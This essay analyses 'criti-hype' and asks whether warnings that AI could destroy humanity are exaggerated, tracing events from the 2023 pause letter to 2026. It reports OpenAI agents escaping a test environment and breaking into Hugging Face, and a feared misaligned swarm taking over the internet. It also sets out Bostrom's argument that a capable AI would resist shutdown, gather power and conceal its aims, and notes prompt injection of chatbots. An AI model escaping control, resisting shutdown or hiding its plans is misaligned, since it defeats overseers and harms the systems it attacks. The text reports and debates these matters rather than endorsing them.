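# Criti-hype and the assumption that transformative AI is near

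## Warnings and promises about AI, and who makes them

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its promoters' exaggerated claims. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in 2021. Critics of the AI industry, many of them scholars of AI ethics, make a similar charge against both the warning that AI may destroy humanity and the promise that it will bring abundance. They argue that both are hype, claiming more for the technology than the evidence supports, and that both serve the companies that build it. The charge sounds odd at first, since a company that calls its own product deadly would seem to be hurting its sales. To judge the charge, readers need to know who issued the warnings, who made the promises, and what kind of AI they had in mind.

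### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition concerns only effects, so the AI need not resemble a human mind, and no single system has to do everything.

In September 2026 a commentator for GZERO Media defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than most humans at most tasks, but added that nobody entirely agrees on the criteria. Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though OpenAI has also tried to claim that it has achieved AGI.

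Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his book *Superintelligence*. People also use this term loosely. Some American lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence describe it as AI too powerful for humans to control. That is a different definition, because a system might outthink people and still obey them.

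One of the three notions can apply without the others. A system that only sped up chemistry might transform an economy without being general, and an AGI that cost more to run than the workers it could replace might change little for years. The GZERO commentator was therefore consistent in denying that AGI exists and finding talk of the apocalypse unconvincing, while expecting in the same article that AI would be the most transformational technology of the era.

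### Four groups that overlap

A doom warning is a public statement that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, have signed one. Some people who issue such warnings want to stop AI development, while others want to slow it down.

Accelerationists argue that people should build AI as fast as possible, some for its benefits and others, including President Trump, to beat a rival.

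AI ethics scholars study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and fraud. One of their centres is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Dylan Baker, a research engineer there, who named exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes among the harms that matter today.

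Sceptics doubt that AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as the other camps suppose. The philosopher Mark Alfano took this view in March 2023, in a comment under Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. He wrote that automating all jobs was "not in the cards" and that language models capture at best part of written language. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, but some people still hold this view.

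Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Alfano also said that the real danger was loss of control to the ultra-wealthy, which is closer to an ethics scholar's complaint than to a purely technical doubt. Ted Cruz, one of the US Senate's loudest advocates of beating China at AI, has called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Company leaders express views from both the doom and acceleration camps, often in a single text. The clearest case is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with the prospect of curing most major diseases within five to ten years and turns, one paragraph later, to loss of control and bioterrorism. He is not fully an accelerationist, since the essay calls for slower progress, but he shares the accelerationists' hopes and their fear that an authoritarian state will develop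 transformative AI first.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The first of the famous warnings came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outsiders were to audit compliance. The letter also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm, among other measures. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs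 about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that none of this implied a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave both immediate and remote reasons for a pause. Its signatories wrote that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. They added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Extinction was one worry among several, and the first work cited in the footnotes is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, ethics scholars who are critical of doom warnings.

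Over 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Daily Nous reported on it, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. A year later, Aguirre (2024) put the number at more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. It has since reached 31,810, but the moratorium did not happen. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli worried that only careful developers would heed the letter, which might give careless ones the lead.

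The second warning was much shorter, a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The center's *Statement on AI Risk* reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center said it wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

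More than 350 people signed, with Hinton and Bengio listed first. This time Altman, Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of the leading labs, signed too. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, pointed out that Meta's executives were missing. The sentence they signed commits nobody to anything. It contains no pause, deadline or rule, and it no longer mentions jobs or propaganda. Executives could sign it and go on training models, which is one reason people immediately suspected a sales pitch. On the day of publication the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, although he also told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

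In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute demanded more than it had in its 2023 letter. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the letter.

### September 2026 and what followed

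In July 2026, about 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

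Coxon anticipated the charge of hype. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. That makes a financial motive unlikely in his case, but it is not evidence about the motives of the executives he described. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and that he feared the pressure to come.

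Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His figure is a personal estimate, and it covers a longer period than Coxon's statement that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

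Coxon's post drew 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and members of Congress from both parties called for guardrails. Axios also described the companies as being in a bind, because when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, which speed it up again; he wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. A more capable swarm, equally misaligned, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines, he feared. He proposed three steps:

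- outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's, to which Anthropic committed at once;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

He did not ask companies to halt training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He likened studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

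Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India noted in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

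Trump rejected the proposed slowdown. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He wrote on his own social network that all AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that proposals to regulate it favour China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes, but objected that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow and was about to take his company public.

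Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised 81.3 billion dollars, a record according to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but now asked for binding law. His most specific proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is that for 60 to 90 days after completing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks.

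OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI and also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The next day, at an Amazon conference in Las Vegas, he promised a "new renaissance" and said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as reported in ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

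The people who take the danger most seriously were not satisfied with this. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says a 14-day wait slows it to about 85. He wants the car to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also want a stop of some kind and have a bill to ban superintelligence outright, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). None of the three sells AI, which complicates any claim that doom warnings are a sales technique.

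### The charge

In May 2023, Dylan Baker called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". This charge contains four claims. The first, exaggeration, is that those who warn of doom and those who promise abundance both credit AI with powers it does not have and will not have soon. The second, profit, is that this exaggeration helps AI companies sell products, attract investors and shape the rules that bind them. The third, distraction, is that talk of extinction draws public and regulatory attention away from present harms. The fourth, a common picture, is that predictions of doom and of abundance both assume that a mind superior to ours is coming and differ only on how it will treat us. Critics usually make these claims together, but each needs separate evidence, because a warning can be true or exaggerated whether or not the person giving it profits.

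## What criti-hype means

### Vinsel's essay

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, set out the idea in a February 2021 essay on Medium, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He was complaining about fellow critics of technology, including academics, who accept promoters' predictions of extraordinary change and never ask whether it is coming. They disagree with the promoters only about whether the change would be good.

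The essayist Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, quotes Vinsel's examples of technologies that attract inflated claims. AI is just one of them, along with self-driving cars, genetic engineering, the sharing economy, blockchain and cryptocurrencies. Social media was one of Vinsel's main cases. Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma* say the platforms can predict and steer what their users do. Vinsel doubted this claim, which is much the same as what the companies tell advertisers. A viewer frightened by the film has believed the companies' sales pitch. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, repeats the writer Cory Doctorow's name for the supposed product, a "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Believing in it gives people a reason to buy Facebook's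 shares as well as to fear the company.

Vinsel thought research funding helped explain why scholars write this way. The Human Genome Project set aside money for work on its ethical, legal and social implications, and American nanotechnology programmes later did something similar. Scholars who took the money were studying the consequences of a revolution that had not happened yet. A scholar who concluded that nanotechnology would change very little would have weakened the case for her own grant. Vinsel called people who attach themselves to one emerging technology after another "professional concern trolls of technoculture". These incentives are a reason to check what such scholars write, but they cannot show that any one of them was wrong.

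His example from AI was the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the social effects of AI. In 2017 the institute repeated a figure from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises clients on new technology and stands to gain from large numbers about it. When an institute known for criticism repeats such a number, readers are likely to assume somebody has checked it.

Vinsel named two harms: critics give promoters credibility that the evidence does not support, and they draw attention away from problems that people already have. He described the second harm using the historian David Brock's 2019 term "wishful worries". A wishful worry is a problem it would be nice to have, in contrast to the "actual agonies" of the present. For example, parents who fear that gene editing will give rich children an unfair lead in intelligence are assuming that somebody knows how to edit genes for intelligence.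 That assumption makes the worry wishful, even if nobody wants the unfairness.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that progressive academics publicly decry the harms of technology but then study whatever emerging technology is in fashion, even though few people use it yet and it harms nobody. Generative AI no longer fits that description. Enough people now use it that a scholar could take his advice and still study it.

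People who apply the term "criti-hype" to doom warnings tend to leave out two things about Vinsel's 2021 essay. First, the AI Now Institute, which the essay criticised, was not warning of extinction and belongs to the same camp of ethics scholars and critics who now accuse others of hype. Second, the institute was not always credulous. In 2019 it did the kind of checking Vinsel wanted when it wrote that emotion-recognition software rested on "markedly shaky foundations".

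The other is that Vinsel thought exuberance about AI was already fading. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Microsoft later announced a 10-billion-dollar partnership with OpenAI, in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to 40 billion dollars at a valuation of 300 billion, the largest single round ever for a private technology startup. These sums show that Vinsel misjudged the mood, and that someone who is generally good at spotting inflated claims can still guess wrong about one technology. They do not prove that AI can do what its makers claim, since investors can be as gullible as anyone.

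### From outside critics to company insiders

After OpenAI's rise, Horning writes, people began to apply "criti-hype" to fears of an all-powerful AGI gone rogue. Vinsel himself took part in this change as the guest on Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, whose blurb explains that people talk of ruin "when they're selling something". In this newer use, the person who gives the warning also owns the product, whereas the critics of 2021 had nothing to sell, though they were perhaps seeking grants.

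By 2026, critics were making the charge mainly against companies. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) describes a BBC article in which the linguist Emily Bender called the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". In her view, the companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport asked the companies to stop what he called "doom trolling".

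The change was less abrupt than it looks, because *The Social Dilemma* already relied on former employees of the platforms it attacked. But the change strains the definition, since an executive who warns about his own product is not repeating someone else's claims. When Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, he was a promoter of AI making a claim about its power. If the claim was exaggerated, it was hype in the form of a warning. A journalist or campaigner who then repeated it without checking would be engaging in criti-hype in Vinsel's sense.

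Many critics use one word for both executives and campaigners who warn about AI, which makes it easy to misapply evidence about one group to the other. An executive's shareholdings may be a reason to doubt his warning, but they are irrelevant to a campaigner who owns no shares and reached the same conclusion by reading technical papers.

### Hype, moral panic, fear marketing and regulatory capture

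Several neighbouring charges turn up in the same articles as criti-hype, and they need different evidence.

| Charge | Who does it | Must a claim be exaggerated? | Must somebody mean to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Promoters, and those who repeat them | Yes | No, though promoters usually do |
| Criti-hype | Critics | Yes, and it must be the promoters' claim | No |
| Moral panic | The public, the press, campaigners | Yes, the alarm is out of proportion | No |
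| Fear marketing | Sellers | No | Yes |
| Regulatory capture | Regulated firms | No | Yes |

Hype can sustain itself. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, describes a loop in which big promises attract big investments, which produce more hype, which attracts more investment. A critic who repeats the promises to condemn them may unintentionally contribute to this loop.

Moral panic comes closest to criti-hype in the tradition that Horning examines through Neil Postman, a communication scholar who attacked television in 1985 and, later, computers. Postman wrote as though television had taken over America by exploiting fixed human weaknesses, above all a preference for amusement over effort. Horning objects that this makes the technology look irresistible and leaves people with nothing to do but examine their own souls, when they should be setting political limits on how companies use it.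 The underlying idea is called technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

However, a panic over television need not be criti-hype, because no network claimed that its programmes made viewers stupid. Panic and criti-hype overlap only where critics and promoters agree that a technology cannot be stopped. Horning's objection therefore fits some doom warnings badly, such as the 2023 pause letter, which nobody would have signed if they thought AI was unstoppable.

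To accuse a company of fear marketing is to make a claim about intent, namely that the company spreads alarm either to make its product sound powerful or because it also sells the remedy. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a system of identity and finance for an age of AI that Altman's main company is helping to bring about. A reader who commented under Newport's article compared AI companies with the fossil fuel industry, which concealed the harm it did. AI companies announce the harm they do, the reader wrote, but "presumably" for the same goal of raising money. The comment assumes this motive without giving evidence for it. To prove the charge, a critic would have to show what the executives wanted, and an effect on sales does not show that.

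Regulatory capture doesn't require exaggeration either. A firm could give an accurate warning, win a licensing rule because of it, and benefit because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Establishing whether AI companies have done this requires evidence on profit.

### Hard cases

Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning, is a fair example of a sincere insider. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others for an MIT Technology Review series on correcting hype, and reports that they were still worried. Their worry is probably sincere, since they kept it after it had gone out of fashion.

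Yet people can engage in criti-hype in good faith, by repeating inflated claims they believe. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's forecasts, grants that most of those who warned that AGI was near had good intentions and wanted to slow AI down. He says they sped it up instead, because they accepted too much hype. His accusation holds only if the forecasts were far off and made companies hurry. If the forecasts were roughly right, the warnings might still have been unwise, but they would not have been hype.

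A warning can be accurate and also help sell a product. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could expose serious security flaws in software, and limited who could use it. The announcement also gave potential customers reason to think the model was powerful. A "poison" label on a pesticide has a similar effect on farmers, but the label is correct if the pesticide kills, even if it also helps the manufacturer's sales. Likewise, Anthropic's announcement was criti-hype or hype only if Mythos could not do what the company said, though it may have been good marketing either way.

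Criti-hype can also hurt the company whose claims it repeats. Suppose a company falsely boasts to advertisers that its social network controls users' minds. A campaigner persuades the public that the boast is true, and half of them close their accounts. The company loses money, but the campaigner has still adopted and spread its exaggeration. So profit cannot be part of the definition. Vinsel expected criti-hype to help promoters, and often it may, but that is a prediction about its effects.

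The last case is a critic who exaggerates a present harm. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) discusses what he calls Impossible AI, systems that are claimed to do something no system could do, such as reading criminal tendencies from a face. One of his examples is emotion-recognition software, which is already on the market. In 2021, Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat from Oregon, worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma argues that this worry might lead Congress to ban the software at protests, which would do nothing for people judged by the same software in job interviews or criminal investigations. Worse, he argues, a senator would have conceded that the product works, and the manufacturers could use the concession to sell it where the ban did not apply.

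Criti-hype need not be about the distant future or extinction, since Merkley was talking about neither. An exaggerated criticism counts only if it adopts a promoter's claim. Someone who claimed that a data centre used ten times as much water as it does would be exaggerating a present harm, but this would not be criti-hype, because no company boasts of its water use.

European campaigners opposed the same technology without overstating its power. According to Sharma, early discussion of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which he considers a wishful worry. A coalition of civil society groups argued instead that emotion recognition software does not work. Its makers assume that each emotion has a uniform outward expression, but psychologists have repeatedly found that the link is unreliable and varies between cultures. The campaigners did not get everything they wanted,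 but the final law prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, though it exempts the detection and investigation of crimes.

Sharma can call Merkley's worry criti-hype only because psychologists have studied whether faces reveal feelings. Even so, he admits that many people in research and industry see the difficulty as "a hurdle, not a wall". If someone built a camera that read emotions reliably, Merkley's warning would become accurate. A charge of criti-hype always depends on a judgement of what the technology can do, and the critic has to base that judgement on something other than the companies' advertising or a dislike of the companies.

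Research on AI in general is not as settled. Belsunces Gonçalves cites researchers who say current methods can never produce AGI and others who said in 2023 that language models already amount to it. Whether a claim counts as hype can also change, because a claim that went beyond the evidence in 2021 may be well supported in 2026.

Another difficulty is that most doom warnings are about what may happen. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates a more than 10 per cent chance of doom within a decade. If humanity survives until 2036, that won't show that he exaggerated, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. A critic who calls his figure hype has to argue that the evidence supports a much lower one. That is harder than pointing out that today's chatbots make silly mistakes, although those mistakes may be part of the argument.

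### Deep hype and hype studies

Vinsel wrote about technologies in general and gave no special account of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of technology in Barcelona, has tried to supply one. He defines deep hype as long-lasting overpromising that forecasts a transformation of civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype about a product or a breakthrough ends in disappointment when the product falls short. With deep hype, almost nobody can check the promise in the present, so people are never quite disappointed and money and attention keep coming.

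He finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive, and how it would earn money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that brings in at least 100 billion dollars in profit, a benchmark that doesn't measure intelligence. He argues that company leaders and investors fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people treat as near-facts because they come with scientific authority. He counts extinction among these fictions, and calls existential risk a wishful worry that makes executives look like guardians of humanity.

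Belsunces Gonçalves's account explains how excitement about AGI could outlast so many missed expectations, which Vinsel's does not. One weakness is that some of the promises he calls nearly uncheckable have dates. He quotes Amodei's 2024 statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In a recording in Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than the next. People can check that forecast soon enough. Belsunces Gonçalves could answer that executives will announce a later date, and that words like "might" give them room to do so.

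More seriously, he first calls the feasibility of AGI controversial and later writes that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". His sources support only the weaker claim, which is not enough for his argument. He also says that the pause letter appeared six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate, but Altman testified on 16 May 2023, almost eight weeks after the letter. The mistake is small, but he uses the two events as an example of how elites shape regulation, and their order affects who could have been responding to whom.

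His paper belongs to the field of hype studies, which its founders told Hendrix began in 2024 with a double panel at a conference on science and technology. The field held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. The founders use "hypers" for both people with the power to start hype and those who profit from it, including journalists seeking clicks and politicians who want to look modern. In *Hype Not Noise*, Pollock and Williams, two business scholars in Edinburgh, suggest that hype has gone from background noise to part of the infrastructure of the digital economy.

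Researchers have not settled how much of this is intentional. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025), in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, call hype "a deliberate project" that often benefits elites. In the conversation with Hendrix, however, Bareis wondered whether those who amplify hype understand what they are taking part in. Marché Arends, a South African journalist who spent a year investigating companies that recruit African workers to train language models, prefers to look for intent because she wants to know whom to hold accountable.

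Bareis also argued that any critic who attacks the story of a rogue AGI, himself included, repeats it and takes attention away from older and duller problems. He did not know how best to avoid this. If he is right, even a thorough debunking adds to the hype to some extent. Vinsel's definition is narrower and more useful here, since it covers only critics who accept the inflated claim.

### Blix and Glimmer's objection

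Some critics on the left think the whole vocabulary of hype is a mistake. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it cannot, so calling something hype is a technical claim. They agree that there is plenty of hype and that people should correct false statements, and they admire many of those who do. But they argue that AI is also a set of political projects, which would continue even if all the hype vanished.

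Blix and Glimmer's strongest example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software certainly makes mistakes, and a critic of hype would point to the gap between what the sellers promised and what it does. Blix and Glimmer reply that the mistakes serve the government's purpose. If the government wants more deportations, a false match produces one more. If it wants foreigners to keep quiet, being unable to predict whom the software will pick gives them all a reason to be careful.

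Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. When an executive says that AI will soon replace programmers, the claim serves as an advertisement to investors and a threat to programmers. The threat can work even if the executive is exaggerating, because an employer only needs a machine that is passable and much cheaper than the worker. Blix and Glimmer compare this with flat-pack furniture and fast fashion, which took over their markets without matching the quality of what they replaced. A critic who tells programmers that AI is overrated is therefore right, but may not be helping them much.

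The objection works against anyone who thinks that exposing an exaggeration settles the matter. It is less effective as a reason to set aside the question of what AI can do, because their own examples depend on that question. How far wages fall depends on how many tasks the cheap substitute can do passably, which is a technical question even if the substitute need not do all of them. Their argument about propaganda also rests on a technical claim, that language models are by design unable to tell truth from falsehood.

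It also applies much better to present harms than to extinction. A government can frighten foreign students with bad software, but an AI system would have to be very capable to take over the internet or kill everyone. Nobody can judge a warning about such a system by asking whose political project the warning serves, at least not until they have some idea of whether the system is possible and how close anyone is to building it.

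## Whether the warnings exaggerate what AI can do

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, critics argued that it exaggerated what AI could do. Some of their arguments still hold, but others relied on claims about language models that later models disproved.

### The replies to the pause letter

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter on 31 March 2023, in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They had written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to its description of "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence". They argued that this language inflates what automated systems can do and makes people think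 there is a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output too readily, they argued, and blame the machine for what its builders did, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

The point about accountability holds however capable AI becomes. If a hospital's software wrongly turns patients away, the hospital and the seller are responsible whether the software is crude or advanced. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes the same complaint about the warnings of 2026 and borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that lets people pass the blame along until no one is held responsible. But this tells us little about whether the warnings exaggerate what AI can do, because a company can be fully responsible for a machine that is also very dangerous.

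Gebru and her co-authors also conflated two questions when they called powerful digital minds imaginary. A system's power depends on what it can do, while whether it has a mind depends on what, if anything, goes on inside it. Someone might reasonably deny that a chatbot has a mind and still be surprised by how well its successor can attack a computer network.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focused on what AI could do in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They went through the letter's questions one by one and compared each future danger it raised with a problem that already existed.

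The letter asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the hard part for a propagandist had always been getting people to see lies, not writing them. Freely available models had been able to write disinformation for some time, but nobody had prominently used them to do so. They worried more about careless use. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

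On jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the letter cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence for "human-competitive" AI. OpenAI had just released the model, and its scores on human exams had caused much excitement. They thought such scores were weak evidence of how useful a model would be in the real world. A law graduate who passes the bar exam probably has many other abilities that a lawyer needs and the exam doesn't test, but nobody can assume that about a language model. They called this part of the letter criti-hype, in Vinsel's original sense.

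They accepted that somebody should think about AI's long-term effects, but they thought fears of losing control of civilisation had diverted resources from security holes in the chatbots people were already using. Users had tricked nearly every chatbot into revealing confidential details. An attacker who tricked an assistant connected to someone's email or files could do more damage, even if AI became no more capable.

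Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the letter proposed the wrong remedy. It treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments had managed to hold back, but language models are far cheaper to build and many people know how. A model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a laptop from 2020. The two preferred regulating individual products under safety and consumer protection law.

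### Seymour on goals and causes

After Coxon's resignation, the writer Richard Seymour made a more philosophical argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thought they misunderstood what it means for a machine to have a goal.

He criticizes an argument he traces to Nick Bostrom. In this argument, a machine can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and training may give it a goal its designers did not intend. Whatever the goal, the machine will pursue it better if it has plenty of resources and nobody switches it off or changes it. So it has a reason to protect itself, gather power and hide what it is doing until people can no longer stop it.

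Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that runs only when somebody uses it and has no inner life. Researchers who say that a model "has a goal" are adopting what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means predicting how a thing will behave by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Engineers similarly say that a model in training has the "goal" of reducing its loss function, a measure of the gap between its predictions and the correct answers. Seymour accepts this as shorthand, but argues that a goal in this sense only summarises regular behaviour and does not cause anything. The doom argument requires goals that are causes, because it depends on one goal generating others. He says that criti-hype exploits the slip from the first meaning to the second.

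Concluding that a model wants to survive because it cheated on a test goes well beyond the evidence. Saying that a river "seeks" the sea helps us predict that it will flow downhill, but nobody expects the river to resist a dam or conceal its plans.

The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything. Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who expect doom have long said malice is unnecessary. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else.

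A less fanciful example is a chess program, which has no desires but plays as if it were trying to win, and finds strong moves in positions its programmers never saw. "It is trying to win" may be shorthand, but it is accurate because of real machinery that causes the moves. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, likewise cause its behaviour. If training produces a system that gets around obstacles in a wide range of situations, it may also get around obstacles that people put there deliberately. That would be the same problem for the owner of a computer network whether or not the system counted as having a goal.

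Seymour could rightly answer that somebody still has to show that real models behave like this. Neither he nor Bostrom can settle by argument whether a particular model would evade a shutdown in untested circumstances. But Seymour's claim about persistence is weaker now that companies run language models as agents, which can leave messages and pick up where they stopped. A plan can persist in a file even if the model itself keeps nothing between uses.

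### Six warnings and what came of them

| Warning | Date | Test | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam | February 2019 | Nine months of gradual release | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | Premature |
| Claude Mythos Preview is too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release | April 2026 | Simulated network attacks, benchmarks and counts of flaws found | First model to complete a 32-step attack, against a network with no defenders | Borne out for exploiting flaws; unclear for finding them |
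| AI could let many more people carry out biological attacks within two to three years | July 2023 | Randomised trial with 153 novices | 5.2 per cent finished the laboratory work with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Premature for the models tested; open for later ones |
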